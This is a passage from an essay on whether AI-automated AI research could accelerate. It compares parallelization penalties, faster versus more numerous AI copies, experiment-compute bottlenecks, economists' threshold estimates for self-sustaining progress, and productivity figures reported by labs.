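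*Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a forum post, varies the exponent in Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years under the model's best-guess settings.

Trammell also doubts that λ stays constant. With λ at 0.5, the formula implies that about 2.8 billion times as many researchers could make a year's progress in ten minutes. He gives the example of a robot factory. Its engineers need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements, so no number of them could double its productivity in ten minutes.

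He proposes that useful research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Beyond the number the tools can coordinate, extra copies add nothing until someone improves the tools. If that limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly, AI progress accelerates later than those forecasts predict, or settles at a faster but steady rate.

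### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its supplement on computing, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many copies of these systems the leading company could run on 6% of its computing power.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Assumed speed-up of AI progress |
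|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 4 times |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 times |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 50 times |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 times |

(Dean's summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed for the end of the year.) Over the year, the number of copies doubles and their speed rises 1.9-fold. With λ at 0.5, these changes would multiply research output by only 2.6, but the scenario assumes that the speed-up grows 500-fold. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from its assumption that the AIs become much better researchers.

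Running each copy faster also reduces the total number of tokens the same chips can produce. Dean works out two ways to run a model with 10 trillion weights on 1,000 inference chips of a kind he expected by 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies are 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the chips produce about 15 times fewer tokens in total. Multiplying each copy's speed by n^λ gives the following research output.

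| λ | 440,000 slow copies | 1,000 fast copies | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,200 | 10,700 | Fast, by 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 29,800 | 42,700 | Fast, by 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 401,000 | 170,000 | Slow, by 2.4 times |

The two options are equal when λ is about 0.56, well within the range forecasters consider plausible. A compromise between them might do better than either. Dean expects the company to choose one, averaging about 300,000 copies at 20 times human thinking speed, and to favour speed more in 2028 as extra copies become less useful.

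If λ is 0.5, giving up throughput for speed is worthwhile when speed rises by a larger factor than total throughput falls. On the eight-H100 machine described earlier, going from 200 users to 32 is worthwhile because it makes each answer 3.2 times faster and cuts total throughput by a factor of 1.9. Going from 32 users to one is not, because it makes the answer only 1.7 times faster and cuts throughput by a factor of 19.

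### The slow-corporation argument

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the value of fast AI researchers by imagining a company with very slow human researchers. They compare three companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
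| Ability | nobody above today's median | like a leading AI company | all world-class |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each of which does 50 years of a person's work in one calendar year. This factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock and some gain from better coordination, so the AIs think less than 17 times as fast as people.

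SlowCorp has as much computing as NormalCorp, but most people would expect it to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. They argue that if SlowCorp's disadvantages slow progress that much, AutomatedCorp's similarly large advantages over NormalCorp should speed it up by a similar factor. They estimate that factor at 10 or more, with a best guess of 20.

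They allow for the parallelisation penalty by making the increase in employees much larger than the decrease. A fivefold increase with λ at 0.7 multiplies output by 3.1, about the same as a 50-fold increase with λ at 0.3. With λ at 0.3, the simple formula would give AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's output (50 × 3.2), with most of the gain from speed. A best guess of 20 is an eighth of that, so it already allows for other limits, including the fixed supply of computing.

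Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons the two steps might not be symmetrical. A week is an awkwardly short time for people to start and finish a project. Companies may also have adjusted their staff to suit their computing power. They compare this to growing wheat, where losing 99% of the water ruins the crop but having 100 times as much hardly helps.

They doubt that this explains much, because the computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, and researchers kept finding uses for it. They also imagine aliens 50 times slower than people, wondering how much faster research would go at human speed. The aliens could just as easily conclude, wrongly, that extra speed would no longer help.

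This is a good reply to anyone who assumes without evidence that speed has stopped mattering. It is less helpful for estimating the size of the gain, since that depends on a guess about SlowCorp. The comparison also leaves out a serial limit. With 50 years available, AutomatedCorp could train a model for five years on 50,000 H100s. A real company would have to do the same training in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million H100s, which is possible only if the run divides well among that many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference, but it matters because of larger batches and slow connections between chips.

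### Experiments still take time

Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment. Suppose a researcher spends two days planning and writing code, then waits three days for a training run to finish. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast would cut the two days to about an hour, but the whole cycle would still take just over three days, making it only 1.6 times as fast. More copies could run other experiments during the wait if there were enough chips, but they couldn't use the first experiment's result any sooner. Trammell points out that more computing allows more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one.

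Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, lists the computing power that large experiments need and the time they take as possible bottlenecks. Smaller experiments would ease both, but some algorithms work well only at large scale, as the comparison between LSTMs and transformers showed.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress also take this limit seriously. In Dean's forecast, experiments use 35% of the leading company's computing by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, while running AI researchers uses only 6%. He keeps the share for AI researchers low because more of them would produce more ideas than the company could test.

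*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the group behind AI 2027, gives experiments an even larger role. It puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups before then. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but this helps less and less as the company runs short of chips to run them on.

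In that model, the fastest progress comes from better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. An AI with good taste learns more from each experiment, which is a different advantage from thinking faster or running more copies. One of the forecasters adds that a company with a huge AI workforce could switch to research that needs fewer experiments, so the need for experiments may limit progress less than it would with today's methods.

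### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this with data. By an intelligence explosion, they mean that AI researchers improve their own algorithms at an ever-increasing rate, without needing more chips. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate of

θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of current algorithms, K is the computing available for research, L is human and AI labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further discovery, and λ is again the parallelisation penalty, which they didn't estimate. F combines computing and labour, and the key question is how easily one can replace the other.

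If labour can easily replace computing, an explosion happens when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it can't, φ alone has to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from labour to computing when computing becomes relatively cheaper. A value above 1 means that one can easily replace the other. They got 2.58 from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a larger share of their money on it.

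They then measured computing by how many nearly full-sized experiments it could run. As the largest models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative to them. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would bring no extra progress.

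The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but a large change over the years could have distorted both results.

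One reply to Whitfill and Wu was that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so each researcher can still run as many experiments as before. Whitfill answered that this holds only if experiments are limited by total computing. If researchers need nearly full-sized experiments, more efficient algorithms also increase the effective size of the largest models, so the experiments have to grow too, which cancels the gain. He added that a company might avoid this by no longer training larger models.

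The same disagreement weakens Greenblatt and Lifland's point about AlexNet. Research compute has grown enormously since 2012, but the leading models have too, so the number of nearly full-sized experiments has grown much less.

### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Tom Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu, Trammell and five other economists published a broader analysis, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method for comparing benchmarks. The calculation has three steps.

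1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and the economists assume that research effort also tripled each year. Doubling research effort should therefore double the efficiency of algorithms in the long run.
2. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
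3. To keep the cycle going, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain. They conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, although they think the effect of each point is growing.

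The margin is smaller than it looks, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and growth in research effort stays the same, the threshold falls to about 9%, which matches the observed figure. At tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it falls to 7%.

But the 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% a point. The threshold also applies to all research effort, including experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, a rough rule in the analysis implies that making workers four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. That is 3% a point, and it would be lower if experiments were a strict bottleneck.

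In a 2026 note published by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model, omits experiments and covers only the question of when AI can replace human researchers, so it doesn't resolve the dispute.

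None of this work settles whether faster systems are worth more than additional copies either. Whitfill and Wu, like Cunningham and colleagues, measure AI labour by the total computing used to run it, so a thousand copies count as the same amount of research labour as a hundred copies running ten times as fast.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish some figures on how their own researchers use AI. All are self-reported, and most measure activity rather than progress. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. This spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

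*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several more figures. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

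These figures suggest that AI already does a lot of the work, but they can't show how much of the benefit came from more agents, faster agents or better ones. More spending could pay for any of these, and extra code may not lead to better algorithms.

Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers could give teams of agents a fixed period to make a small language model train more efficiently, and add agents until they mostly duplicate each other's work. Because the period is short, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas should affect the result less than it affects historical data. The test could also compare faster agents with more agents, since OpenAI already offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed. One team could use many agents at standard speed and another fewer fast ones, with the same total tokens and the same chips for experiments.
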